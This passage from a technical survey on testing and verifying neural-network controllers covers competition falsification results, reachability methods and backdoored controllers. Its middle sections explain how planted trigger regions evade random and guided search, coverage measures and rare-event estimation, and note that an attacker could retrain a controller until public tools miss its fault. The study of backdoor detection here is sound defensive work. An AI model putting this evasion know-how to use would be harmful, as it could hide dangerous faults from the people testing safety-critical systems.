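| GLLMPro | no result | 10 (158) | no result | 8 of 10 |
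| ConBO-LS | 10 (367) | 10 (76) | 10 (144) | 7 of 10 |
| Part-X | 10 (15) | 10 (146) | 10 (191) | 10 of 10 |
| FReaK (2025) | 10 (2) | 10 (37) | 10 (165) | 10 of 10 |

Random sampling does surprisingly well. On NN in the prescribed format, the 2026 tools needed between a fifth and three fifths as many simulations as random sampling, but when teams chose their own format, random sampling was faster than ATheNA, ForeSee and ConBO-LS. It found violations of nine of the ten transmission requirements in every run. Because violations on these problems are common enough to find by luck, a tool's success on them is weak evidence that its search strategy works.

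Violations of NNx are much rarer. Random sampling found eight in about 6,660 simulations, or roughly one in 830. NNx depends only on the first 3 seconds, and the first constant segment lasts 13 seconds, so the second and third targets have no effect. The tools are therefore searching a single interval 0.1 wide, in which the violating targets have a total width of about 0.0001. Several tools found them reliably, but ForeSee never did. In their own formats, none of the 2026 entrants that reported an ordinary search on NNx found a violation, whereas FReaK had succeeded in all ten runs the year before, after an average of 192 simulations.

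Small changes to a requirement can affect success as much as the choice of tool. In the prescribed format, raising the tolerance in NN from 0.03 to 0.04 cut ForeSee's successful runs from ten to five and ConBO-LS's from ten to zero.

Some requirements on conventional controllers are just as hard to falsify. Random sampling never pushed the car's speed to the limit of 120 within 20 seconds, and neither ARIsTEO nor ATheNA managed it in either format. CRLFal violated all ten transmission requirements, including this one, in all ten runs with its budget of 100 simulations. However, it reported no successes on the magnet or the condenser, so its strong results are not evidence of how well it works on neural controllers.

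### The steam condenser

The condenser's controller is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. In 2025, FReaK found a violation of the condenser's pressure requirement in each of ten runs with its own input format, after an average of 45 simulations, and the organizers' checker confirmed all ten. The results got worse in 2026 because FReaK was absent, and none of the tools that reported results that year found a violation in either format.

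Older results help explain why the condenser is so difficult. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool called zlscheck, whose developers rewrote every model by hand in a language that lets the tool compute exact gradients of the robustness value. The rules then called for 50 runs of at most 300 simulations each. When zlscheck could change the steam flow every 0.2 seconds, it found a violation in all 50 runs, after an average of 2.1 simulations. In the prescribed format, which allows a change only every 1.75 seconds, it found none. The plant and the controller were the same in both cases, so violations probably require rapid changes in the flow.

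A reinforcement learning tool called falsify failed in all 50 runs, even though it could change the input flow every 0.1 seconds. S-TaLiRo's gradient search succeeded in all 50 of its runs using its own input format, and FReaK later succeeded without using gradients of the real system.

Only ARIsTEO appeared to solve the condenser in both formats. In 2020 it reported a violation on the first simulation in every run, but the competition did not yet validate results. In 2025 and 2026, with validation in place and a budget five times as large, ARIsTEO found no violations, so its 2020 result deserves little weight.

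### Networks trained to be falsified

Falsification researchers have few test problems, and many of them are easy. The program FalBenchGen generates new ones by training a neural network for a chosen STL formula. Deyun Lyu, a member of the ForeSee team, proposed five of these networks, named SB1 to SB5, for the 2025 competition. Khandait and colleagues describe each as a model trained on input and output traces that satisfy a specific formula. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which presents FlexiFal, the networks are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that can retain information over many steps.

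Each network takes one or two input signals between 0 and 1 and produces one or two output signals over 24 seconds. An input may jump at most once every 6 seconds, so each input signal consists of four values and the search has four or eight dimensions. SB1 has the simplest requirement, that the output b always stays below 20. SB2 requires that at every moment up to second 18, either b is above 90 or it falls below 50 within the next 6 seconds.

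The results for 2026 vary widely:

- SB1: ATheNA found a violation in 3 of 10 runs, after 860 simulations on average. ARIsTEO and ForeSee found none.
- SB2: no tool found a violation, in 2025 or 2026.
- SB3: FlexiFal succeeded in all ten runs, after 1,325 simulations on average. ATheNA succeeded in 8, ForeSee in 5 and ARIsTEO in 1.
- SB4 and SB5: the fastest entries succeeded in all ten runs, after averages of 21 and 9 simulations. ForeSee succeeded in 6 and 4 runs.

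In 2025, FlexiFal also succeeded on SB1, SB4 and SB5, but it took averages of 4,000 to 7,000 simulations, far above the limit of 1,500. Those successes do not appear in the 2026 results. ATheNA had help from handwritten scores, including one for SB2 that favors a first input near 0.35 and a second near 0, but it still found no violation of SB2. So far nobody can tell from the competition whether SB2 has a violation among the permitted inputs that is hard to find, or has none.

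Of the systems in the competition, these networks come closest to having a planted fault. Their behavior comes from training data that someone assembled with a particular requirement in mind, much as the attackers in *Stop-and-Go* assembled poisoned examples. The networks also follow no physical law that would make a violation predictable.

SB networks still differ from backdoored controllers. An SB network stands in for the whole closed loop, with no separate plant, so a search doesn't first have to steer a physical process into a trigger region. The network also doesn't have to imitate a clean controller outside that region. Most importantly, FalBenchGen is meant to compare search tools, whereas an attacker would want them all to fail.

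### Learned and conventional controllers compared

Two studies ran the same tools on conventional and learned controllers for the same plants. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) collected nine industrial systems, including a lane-keeping assistant, a chemical reactor and a steam condenser. They used reinforcement learning to train replacements for the conventional controllers. Then they tested each system's main safety requirement with two algorithms from Breach and two from S-TaLiRo, in 30 runs of up to 300 simulations.

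On the condenser, all four algorithms found a violation of the requirement in the first simulation of every run with the conventional controller, but never found one with any of the three learned controllers. Results on the chemical reactor were nearly the same. On lane keeping, however, every algorithm found violations for three of the four learned controllers in at least 28 of 30 runs, and needed fewer simulations on average than for the conventional controller.

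The ranking of the algorithms also changed with the controller. On a fuel control system, Breach's Nelder-Mead search found a violation in all 30 runs for two learned controllers, after about 7 and 6 simulations, but in none for the conventional controller. S-TaLiRo's two algorithms succeeded in 9 and 11 runs on the conventional controller and in none on the two learned ones. Every algorithm failed in all its runs on at least one controller that another algorithm falsified.

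Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods, most of them designed for conventional controllers, are not effective enough for learned ones. Their fuel system results support this, since one algorithm found violations that others missed. The condenser results are weaker evidence because the learned controllers may have been safer, leaving no violations for the tools to find. In an earlier test with 100 random inputs, the condenser's conventional controller overshot the limit, but its learned controllers did not.

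*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares the structure of Simulink models for eight of these systems. The versions with learned controllers averaged 141.5 core blocks and 312 connections, compared with 116.5 blocks and 274 connections for the conventional versions. For lane keeping and the chemical reactor, however, the learned version had fewer blocks.

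They then ran S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing on eight requirements for three of the systems, with 30 runs of up to 300 simulations. On average, it found violations in 26.25 of the 30 runs for the conventional controllers and 18.25 for the learned ones. They report that it found violations of seven of the eight requirements with conventional controllers and five with learned ones, although their table lists eight and six. They conclude that learned controllers need adapted verification methods and suggest that the added complexity makes faults harder to detect. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the two versions also control the plant differently.

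Yusuf and Gaaloul's condenser results show how much success depends on the exact requirement. S-TaLiRo found violations in 24 to 29 of 30 runs for each of four learned controllers. Song and colleagues had found none with the same algorithm and budget, and three of the training methods were the same. But Song and colleagues let the pressure deviate by 0.5 in either direction, a band 1 unit wide, while Yusuf and Gaaloul used the competition's band from 87 to 87.5, which is half as wide. Almost every tool fails to falsify the competition's recurrent controller, even though it has to stay within the same narrow band. Knowing that a controller is neural therefore tells you little about how hard it is to falsify.

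The learned condenser controllers also took longer to falsify, about 59 to 86 seconds compared with 0.2 seconds for the conventional one. The gap is probably due mostly to how easily the conventional controller fails, since one simulation was enough to falsify it in the earlier study.

### Faults that someone has tried to hide

None of these comparisons measures how often a tool misses a known fault. To measure that, researchers would have to plant faults of known size and location in controllers and count how many the tools find. The competition instead uses requirements that ordinary behavior nearly violates. Ernst and colleagues say they set the limits for the fuel control system to make falsification possible but reasonably hard. The car's speed limit of 120 is similar, because full throttle takes the car just past it. Near such a limit, an optimizer can follow a slope toward a violation,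 which a localized planted fault doesn't provide.

The teams can also tune their tools on the problems they will report. ATheNA's handwritten scores are one example. FlexiFal's developers chose the size of the initial dataset by trial and error, looking for the smallest that still led to a violation. The published averages leave out the simulations used for this tuning. Someone inspecting a suspect controller has no known violation to tune against and can't tell whether a failed search needs different settings.

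The tests are also limited in what they vary. For the magnet, the condenser and the transmission, the tools change only the input signal. The F-16 is the only plant in the 2026 competition whose starting state varies, and its controller is conventional. These tests would reach a trigger region defined by the plant's state, like the one in *Stop-and-Go*, only if a permitted input happened to drive the plant into it.

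Finally, nobody built the competition's neural controllers to resist falsification. The magnet's controller comes from a software company's demonstration, and the condenser's from a research paper on testing. Most of the competing tools are public, so before delivering an altered controller, an attacker could run them on it and retrain it until none of them finds the fault.

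## How small trigger regions escape simulation, and how coverage is measured

An attacker can help a planted fault survive testing by shrinking its trigger region, and a tester can respond by running more simulations. This is usually enough when the trigger depends on a single variable. When it depends on several at once, the number of simulations needed soon becomes impossibly large, unless the scores guide the search toward the trigger region.

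### How many random runs are enough

Suppose a tester draws starting states independently and evenly from the initial set, and a share p of them leads to a violation. One run misses with probability 1 − p, and m runs all miss with probability (1 − p)^m. For a 95% chance of at least one violation, this number must be no more than 0.05, so

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Conversely, if m random runs find no violation, p is below 3/m with 95% confidence. If 1,500 random simulations, the competition's budget, find no violation, this bound is 0.2%, so a controller that starts up 1,000 times a day could still fail about twice a day on average.

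In the running example, the second controller maps a state x to 0.5x plus the bump. Near 0.8, the next state exceeds 2 only if the bump adds more than about 1.6, which happens within 0.0047 of its center. The violating states cover a length of about 0.0093 in an interval of length 2, so p is about 0.0047 and about 640 runs are enough. With 1,500 random simulations, a tester would miss this bump less than once in a thousand attempts.

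If the plant has two independent variables of this kind and the trigger requires both to be near 0.8 at once, the probability becomes p², and the number of runs rises to about 140,000. With five variables, the number of runs is about 1.4 trillion, which would take 43 years at a thousand simulations per second. The network needs only a few more ReLUs for each extra variable.

### Region size and the share of runs that reach it

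The probability p is the share of starting states whose trajectories cross the trigger region. These states form the part of the initial set that lies in the region's backward reachable set. Depending on the plant, this part can be much larger or smaller than the trigger region.

Moving the bump from 0.8 to 0.2 makes the violation easier to find by simulation. The violating states around 0.2 are about 0.0073 wide. Because the loop halves the state at every step, starting states near 0.4 reach them after one step and those near 0.8 after two. The group near 0.4 is twice as wide as the one near 0.2, and the group near 0.8 is four times as wide. Together, the three groups make p about 0.026, so 115 runs suffice. If the plant doubled its state at every step instead, each extra step before the trigger would halve the width of the group. Most controllers are meant to bring the plant towards a target,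 so long simulations are good at finding triggers near the target and poor at finding those in states that the plant reaches only from unusual starts.

The robot Trojan of Younesi and colleagues has a small trigger region that many runs reach. The controller's five inputs are the robot's two position coordinates, its heading, and the two coordinates of its goal. The Trojan is a small second network whose output multiplies both wheel speeds. It should output 1 everywhere except in a 20-by-20-centimeter square around the charging station. There, one version outputs 0, which stops the robot, and another outputs 10, which makes it lurch forward.

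The square covers 0.25% of a 4-by-4-meter room, so a tester who placed the robot at random and checked only its first command would need about 1,200 trials. But the robot enters the square whenever it goes to recharge. In the simulation of the first version, it completed its normal route and then stopped about 9 centimeters from the charging point. A single run that includes recharging is enough to find this failure if the robot is required to reach the charger, while a test of the daily route alone would never find it.

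The researchers note that a trigger can also combine the robot's pose with its goal. In the same room, also requiring a heading within a 10-degree range would raise the number of trials from 1,200 to about 43,000. Requiring the goal to be inside one particular 20-centimeter square as well would raise it to about 17 million.

The Trojan had little effect on normal driving, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Outside the square, its output differed from 1 by an average of 1.1% of its range in the first version and 3.4% in the second. The second version's range is 1 to 10, so the average deviation was about 0.3, which a careful comparison of wheel speeds might reveal. The published tracking errors (54.8 for the original controller and 57.8 for the network that imitates it) were measured without the Trojan. Younesi and colleagues did not test any detection method.

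### When the robustness value leads away from the trigger

A guided search can need far fewer runs than 3/p, but only if the robustness value ρ falls on the way to the violation. In the running example, ρ mostly falls in the wrong direction. For "always |x| ≤ 2", starting states unaffected by the bump have ρ = 2 − |x|, because the state only shrinks afterwards. ρ therefore drops steadily from 2 in the middle of the initial set to 1 at its edges. The bump changes ρ only for starting states within about 0.0087 of 0.8, where it makes the next state larger than the starting one.

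A search that starts at 0.55 and moves up in steps of 0.1 goes from 0.75 to 0.85, and its score improves from 1.25 to 1.15, just as it would with the clean controller. Breach's first phase tries the corners, −1 and 1, and gets the best scores outside the bump. Bayesian optimization does no better. Once its samples lie along two straight lines, its model predicts ρ = 1.2 at x = 0.8 with little uncertainty, which gives no reason to simulate there.

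The zone in which ρ reacts to the bump is 0.0173 wide, so a search with steps shorter than that can't jump over it. Inside the zone, ρ falls by about 3 for every 0.01 of movement, and following the gradient leads to the violation. Any search that starts between 0 and 0.8 then succeeds, and about 40% of starts fall in that range. Six random restarts give a 95% chance of finding the violation and take roughly 150 simulations. However, the gradient method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos lengthens its steps after each improvement, which makes it more likely to jump over the bump.

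This works only because a search on a line must pass through every point between its start and end. In two or more dimensions, a path towards the edge usually passes beside the trigger region. Restarts then act as random samples with a slightly larger target, the zone where ρ reacts. This lowers the number needed from 640 to about 345 for one variable, and from 1.4 trillion to about 60 billion for five, which is still far too many to run.

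*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the tool of that name, says that local searches often get stuck in poor regions because ρ is such an irregular function of the input, but that restarts have solved this in some cases. Song and colleagues found that each of their four algorithms failed on some controller. They relate their results to the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no optimizer beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. An attacker who knows which optimizers a tester uses can pick a problem that suits none of them.

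### Tree search for trigger sequences

Some backdoors respond to a sequence of actions by another agent, such as an opponent in a simulated game. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *PolicyCleanse* that the search space is huge because the actions can be continuous and the length of the sequence is unknown. Their detector trains a second network to play the opponent, using the negative of the suspect agent's reward, so the network learns actions that make the agent do badly. It acts for a fixed number of steps and then stands still for 50 more, because the damage becomes clear only after about 40 steps.

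Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, replace the training with Monte Carlo tree search. Their method needs a simulator and the ability to run the agent, but no access to its weights. Each node of the tree is a state of the game, and each branch is an action by the opponent. One round of the search works as follows:

1. Follow the tree to a state at its edge.
2. Choose a new opponent action. With a fixed probability ω, draw it evenly from all possible actions. Otherwise, draw it from the actions that lie closer to the best one tried so far than to any other tried action.
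3. Simulate the agent's response and the rest of the run, and score the result by how much reward the agent loses.
4. Pass the score back up the tree. Each branch keeps the highest score found beneath it, so one successful sequence is enough to attract further search.

At the end, the method replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, an ant and a humanoid, that race an opponent to a goal. They also tested it on controllers for a simulated wireless network. Some of these controllers had backdoors that responded to their triggers almost always, others moderately often and others rarely. The table gives the share of random seeds for which each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

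| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Wireless, responds almost always | Wireless, moderately often | Wireless, rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 58.6% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5% | 60.9% | 94.9% | 48.4% | 12.1% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% |

The method found no triggers in clean agents. For the humanoid, it needed an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. If all seeds were equally hard, the 3.0% result for random actions would imply success in about 3 of every 100,000 episodes, so random search would need about 100,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a trigger.

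This is some of the best evidence that guidance can find deliberately planted behavior. The guidance depends on the damage showing up in the reward and on better-scoring actions lying close to each other. Neither condition helps much in the running example. Suppose the search treats the starting state as its only action and uses ρ as its score. The best state so far will soon be near −1 or 1, so nearly all its chances of hitting the bump come from the even draws in step 2. If those make up half of all draws, the search needs about 1,280 simulations, twice as many as random sampling. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss low-probability triggers, and suggest repeating it with different seeds.

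### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how an attacker can build a backdoor from a digital signature scheme, the kind of method software companies use to authenticate updates. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest, and misbehaves only if it is. Producing such an input requires a secret key. The paper proves that someone who can run the model but not inspect it has a negligible chance of finding any input on which it behaves differently from the original, whatever search method they use.

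The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature in a feasible amount of time and that the tester can't read the weights, where the signature check might be visible. A second construction in the same paper stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, but it covers only particular kinds of networks with random features, and it assumes that certain other mathematical problems, including one related to lattices, are hard to solve.

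For a controller, the first construction also needs inputs large enough to hold a signature. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, while a state variable in the usual double precision has 53 significant bits, and sensor noise corrupts the least significant of them. A water tank's ordinary behavior will practically never produce a valid signature, but an attacker who can send forged sensor messages or alter the fine detail of a camera image could supply one. The theorem is therefore a strong limit on testing for forged inputs, but a much weaker one on searching for dangerous states that the plant reaches without tampering.

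### Measuring how evenly the samples are spread

Coverage is the share of possible starting states, inputs or behaviors for which a search justifies a conclusion. The simplest measures depend only on where the samples lie.

Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the search space that contains no sample. Grid dispersion approximates it by measuring the distance from each point of a fixed grid to the nearest sample. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a box's share of the samples and its share of the volume, taken over every box that starts at the lowest corner of the search space. A discrepancy of 0 would mean a perfectly even spread, and some tools report 1 minus the discrepancy as their coverage.

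A tester who knows how large the dangerous region is can use either measure to guarantee a hit. In the running example, 215 evenly spaced starting states leave gaps of 0.0093, slightly less than the width of the violating interval, so one of them must fall inside it. Their star discrepancy is 0.0023, half of p. The same spacing needs about 46,000 samples for two variables and 460 billion for five. A regular grid needs about a third as many samples as random sampling in any number of dimensions, but this saving doesn't change which problems are feasible.

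A tester who doesn't know the size of the trigger region can easily overrate a good coverage score. For example, 100 evenly spaced starting states from −0.99 to 0.99 have a star discrepancy of 0.005, which gives a coverage of 99.5%. But the bump begins at one sample, 0.79, and ends at the next, 0.81, so the two controllers give the same command in all 100 cases.

Pedrielli and colleagues make the related criticism that it is difficult to justify a conclusion when a search finds no violation, even if the search is driven by coverage of the search space, as in Nahhal and Dang (2007). Evenly spaced samples can prove safety only if there is a known limit on how fast ρ can change between them. The bump has a slope of about 300. If a tester knew that no slope in the first step exceeded this and every sample had ρ ≥ 1, about 300 evenly spaced samples would prove the first step safe. For two steps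 the possible slopes multiply, and the number of samples rises to about 90,000. Set computation instead uses the plant's equations and the network's weights to work on whole cells of states.

### Neuron coverage over time

Other measures are based on activity inside the network. Neuron coverage measures which units of a network the tests activate, much as code coverage measures which lines of a program they execute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such methods. The methods rest on the assumption that exercising more of a network's behavior makes a test more likely to reveal an error. The survey lists the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

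*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) notes that some falsification tools for learned controllers guide their search with information from inside the controller or plant. One of them, FalsifAI, from the developers of ForeSee, records the outputs of the controller's neurons throughout a simulation. Under its simplest criterion, a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold at some moment. Other criteria take time into account, for example by requiring the output to stay above the threshold for a certain period. FalsifAI uses coverage to find new kinds of behavior, then minimizes ρ starting from the inputs it found.

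The simplest criterion fails on the running example. The bump's three ReLUs switch on at 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. A run from 0.9 switches on all three, and a run from 0.5 leaves them all off. These two safe simulations give 100% coverage because each neuron has been both on and off. The bump appears only when the first neuron is on and the third is off. Counting combinations of on and off states would expose the gap, but a network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2^100 combinations.

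Coverage works better when it also measures how long a neuron stays on. Since the clean loop halves the state at every step, a run that avoids the bump can keep the first neuron on for only one reading. The run from 0.8 goes to 3.4, 1.7 and 0.85, so the neuron stays on for four readings in a row. A criterion that requires two readings in a row would remain unmet until the search found the bump, so it would direct a tester to the right neuron. It wouldn't show which starting state to try, though, and an ordinary network also has many neurons that never stay on for long. Neuron coverage can suggest where to search, but even full coverage doesn't limit the size of an undiscovered violation.

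### Estimating the probability of a rare violation

Rare-event methods estimate p directly, with fewer simulations than random sampling. A common one, multilevel splitting, draws perhaps 1,000 random inputs, keeps the 10% with the lowest ρ and makes small random changes to them to produce 1,000 new inputs with ρ at least as low. It repeats this until some inputs have a negative ρ. Each round keeps about a tenth of the remaining input space, so a violation with a probability of 5 in a million takes about six rounds and a few thousand simulations, compared with 600,000 for random sampling. Chen and colleagues mention REStore, a tool that uses rare-event simulation to recover backdoor triggers in supervised learning.

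The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well ρ guides the search towards the unsafe inputs. With one variable, about nine of the first 1,000 inputs would land where the bump affects ρ, but plain random sampling also finds the bump at that sample size. With five variables, almost certainly none of the 1,000 would land there, so the selected inputs would gather at the edges of the initial set, where ρ never falls below 1, and the estimate would shrink towards zero with every round.

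Part-X also estimates the share of violating inputs, and it aims to locate them. It starts with the whole input space as one box and then works through these steps:

1. Simulate some spread-out inputs in each undecided box and fit a statistical model of ρ to the results. Then add more samples where the model expects low values.
2. Use the model to estimate the lowest and highest ρ in the box, with a margin for uncertainty.
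3. Classify the box as satisfying the requirement if the lower estimate is above zero, or as violating it if the upper estimate is below zero.
4. Cut each undecided box in two along a randomly chosen dimension, unless it has reached a minimum size.
5. Keep sampling the classified boxes, and reopen a box if new results contradict its label.

Part-X estimates the violating share, with confidence bounds. Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on the F-16 model, requiring that the aircraft not hit the ground, and made violations rarer by raising the starting altitude. At 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated the violating share at 0.0687%, close to the 0.0679% from random sampling. At 2,338 feet, the share was a few millionths. Part-X found a violation in 35 of 50 runs of 5,000 simulations each, while random sampling found one in 15 of 50 runs of 250,000 each. At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a violation,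 but Part-X's upper bound on the share was still about 9 in a million, which does not rule out violations.

The lowest altitude in a run normally changes gradually with the starting angles, so Part-X can follow it down to a tiny violating region. A planted bump changes ρ only in a small region, so samples elsewhere give no sign of it. With the competition's settings, Part-X would begin the running example with 20 spread-out samples, and about five times in six none would land where ρ reacts to the bump. The next 20 would go mostly to the edges. All 40 would then fit ρ = 2 − |x|, and the tool could label the space as satisfying the requirement. Later samples might still correct the label, but the model would not direct them toward 0.8.

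The theory behind Part-X assumes that the model in each box has passed a check against its own samples. In this case it would pass, because every sample agrees with it. The theory also builds on a general bound for random samples. If m samples all agree with a box's label, then with probability 1 − α the share of the box that disagrees is at most

(ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2·ln m + 1) / m,

where P is a probability assigned to the label. Even in the best case, P = 1, with α = 0.05, 20 samples only show that the label is right for about half of the box. Getting the bound below the bump's share of 0.0047 takes about 4,500 samples, seven times as many as the simple calculation with 3/p.

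The competition results also show that the reported bounds can be wrong. In the 2026 results, Khandait and colleagues list Part-X's 95% bounds but do not analyze them in depth. One requirement is that the car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the prescribed input format, random sampling found a violation after 74 simulations on average, so about 1.3% of inputs violate the requirement. Part-X found violations in all ten of its runs, yet its lower and upper bounds on that share are both zero. The same happened with a requirement on the distances between five cars driving in a row.

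For the steam condenser, Part-X gave bounds of zero using its own input format. However, in the 2025 results of Khandait and colleagues, FReaK had found a violation of the same requirement using its own format. The two tools may have searched different sets of signals, so Part-X's bounds could be correct for the set it searched, but they don't cover every steam flow that the rules allow.

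## Forward reachability: enclosing every trajectory from a set of starting states

Forward reachability propagates the whole initial set to the time horizon, so it covers trigger regions that sampling can miss because they lie between the tested states.

### One control period

Most tools for neural network controllers work through the horizon one control period at a time. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe the cycle for their tool DiffReach:

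1. Start with a set that contains every possible state at the current reading.
2. Bound the network's output over that set. This gives a set of possible commands.
3. Add the command to the plant's state as an extra variable that doesn't change (du/dt = 0), and propagate the enlarged set through the plant's equation until the next reading.
4. Use the resulting set as the start of the next period.

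Xie and Alanwar explain by a short induction why this works. The first set is the initial set, so it contains every possible starting state. If the set at one reading contains every possible state, and the cycle encloses everything that can follow from that set, then the set at the next reading also contains every possible state. The argument does not limit how much larger the computed sets are than the true ones, and tools differ mainly in the size of that excess.

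### Bounding the network

Computing the exact range of a network's output over a set of inputs is hard. For ReLU networks, even finding the smallest input change that alters a classifier's decision is NP-complete, so exact methods are practical only for very small networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a faster method called CROWN. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and combines the lines into linear bounds on the whole network, an approach also known as linear bound propagation.

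Take the first neuron of the bump in the running example, which computes ReLU(y) with y = x − 0.79. Over the initial set [−1, 1], y runs from l = −1.79 to u = 0.21. If l were positive, the neuron would simply return y, and if u were negative, it would return zero. In either case the neuron would be linear and need no approximation. Here y can have either sign, which makes the neuron unstable. CROWN encloses its output between two lines:

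- The upper line is u/(u − l)·(y − l) = 0.105·(y + 1.79). It joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.
- The lower line is α·y, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

At y = 0 the neuron outputs 0, while the upper line gives 0.188.

CROWN then substitutes these lines into the network, working backwards from the output to the input. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line of each neuron that enters with a positive weight and the lower line of each neuron that enters with a negative weight. The bump is 300·[ReLU(x − 0.79) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.80) + ReLU(x − 0.81)]. In terms of x, the upper lines of the first and third neurons are 0.105·(x + 1) and 0.095·(x + 1), so

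bump ≤ 300·[0.2·(x + 1) − 2α·(x − 0.80)].

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum lies at one end of the interval and the tool doesn't have to search for it. With α = 0, the maximum is 120. With α = 0.1, the terms in x cancel and the bound drops to 108. The same calculation gives a lower bound of −108. A version called α-CROWN looks for such slopes by gradient descent.

The bump's true range is from 0 to 3. The bounds are loose because CROWN relaxes each neuron separately. It lets the first neuron be on its upper line while the second is on its lower line at the same x, a combination the real network never produces. The bounds are still valid, and they can be computed quickly for large networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on this method, first among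 seven tools for analyzing networks in isolation.

### Flowpipes from Taylor models

In the running example, the plant's state is x₀ + u·t, where x₀ is the state at the last reading and t is the time since then. Most plants have no such formula, so tools build a flowpipe, a chain of sets that each cover a short time interval and together contain every trajectory.

The most common building block is the Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Consider the plant dx/dt = −x with starting states in [−1, 1] and a time step of 0.1 seconds. One flowpipe step goes as follows:

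1. Build the polynomial by Picard iteration, which inserts the current guess into the plant's equation and integrates. The constant guess x₀ leads to x₀ − x₀t, and the next round gives p = x₀ − x₀t + x₀t²/2.
2. Guess an interval for the error, for instance ±0.001.
3. Put p and the guessed interval through another round. The result differs from p by at most t³/6 + 0.001·t, which is about 0.00027 at the end of the step.
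4. Compare the two intervals. Since ±0.00027 lies inside ±0.001, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution stays within the guessed distance of p. If the new interval had been larger, the tool would have to enlarge its guess and try again.

Repeating step 3 narrows the interval to about ±0.00019. The interval must also cover the computer's rounding errors, so *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) uses a library that controls the direction of rounding.

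Taylor polynomials work best on small sets because they are built around a single point. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1. An enclosure built on a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the function's true range, while one built on a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which is fitted to the whole interval, is 1.3 times as wide. They also show that the problem is worst for controllers that switch sharply. For a smooth switch 1/(1 + e^(−x/s)), Taylor polynomials centered on the switching point fail on any set that extends further than π·s from it, whatever their degree. If a smooth trigger switches over a distance of s = 0.01, the set can extend only about 0.03 to either side.

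### Lost correlations and the wrapping effect

A tool can bound the network and the plant well and still produce useless results if it doesn't track how the two depend on each other. For example, suppose a tool analyzes the clean controller u = −0.5x and stores the state and the command as separate intervals. At the start, x is in [−1, 1] and u is in [−0.5, 0.5], so the tool computes that x' = x + u is in [−1.5, 1.5]. This range includes the case x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the controller outputs −0.5 when x = 1.

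Every further step multiplies the computed half-width by 1.5. It reaches 2.25 at step 2, past the limit of 2, so the tool has to report "unknown" even though the loop is safe over any horizon. After ten steps the computed half-width is about 58, while the true half-width is about 0.001.

The solution is to keep the shared cause of both quantities as a symbol. The starting state becomes x = α, where α ranges from −1 to 1. Then the command is −0.5α and the next state is α − 0.5α = 0.5α. After ten steps the state is 0.5¹⁰·α, which gives the true half-width of about 0.001. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) applies this idea to whole control loops. It describes the network and the plant with linear expressions in shared symbols, then extends the method to polynomial expressions.

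With two or more state variables, boxes cause a further loss called the wrapping effect. Suppose the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright square around the rotated one has sides √2 times as long. If a tool replaces the rotated square with this larger one after every step, the sides are 16 times too long after eight steps, when the true square is back where it started. Smaller steps make this worse. After 36 steps of 10 degrees, also a full turn, the sides are about 200 times too long.

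Taylor models reduce the wrapping effect because the polynomial records how each variable depends on the starting state, leaving only the small error interval to be boxed. Iraky and Sogokon also use shrink wrapping, which absorbs the error interval into the polynomial by slightly enlarging its coefficients, so that errors rotate with the set.

These losses badly affected early tools for neural controllers. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), these tools often computed only a set of possible network outputs and passed it to a separate tool for the plant, and the errors compounded rapidly. Later methods instead approximate the network as a function of its input, which preserves the link between state and command. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) were among the first to combine neural controllers with flowpipes from Taylor models.

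### What the tools keep and lose

An interval stores two numbers per variable and no relationships between variables. A polytope also stores limits on combinations such as x₁ + x₂, which lets it follow a tilted set. A zonotope is a center point plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

c + β₁·g₁ + β₂·g₂ + … + β_m·g_m.

When two variables share a factor, the zonotope keeps the linear relationship between them. But every zonotope is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors. For example, the points (α, α²) form a piece of a parabola, and any ordinary zonotope that encloses it is a larger, straight-sided shape.

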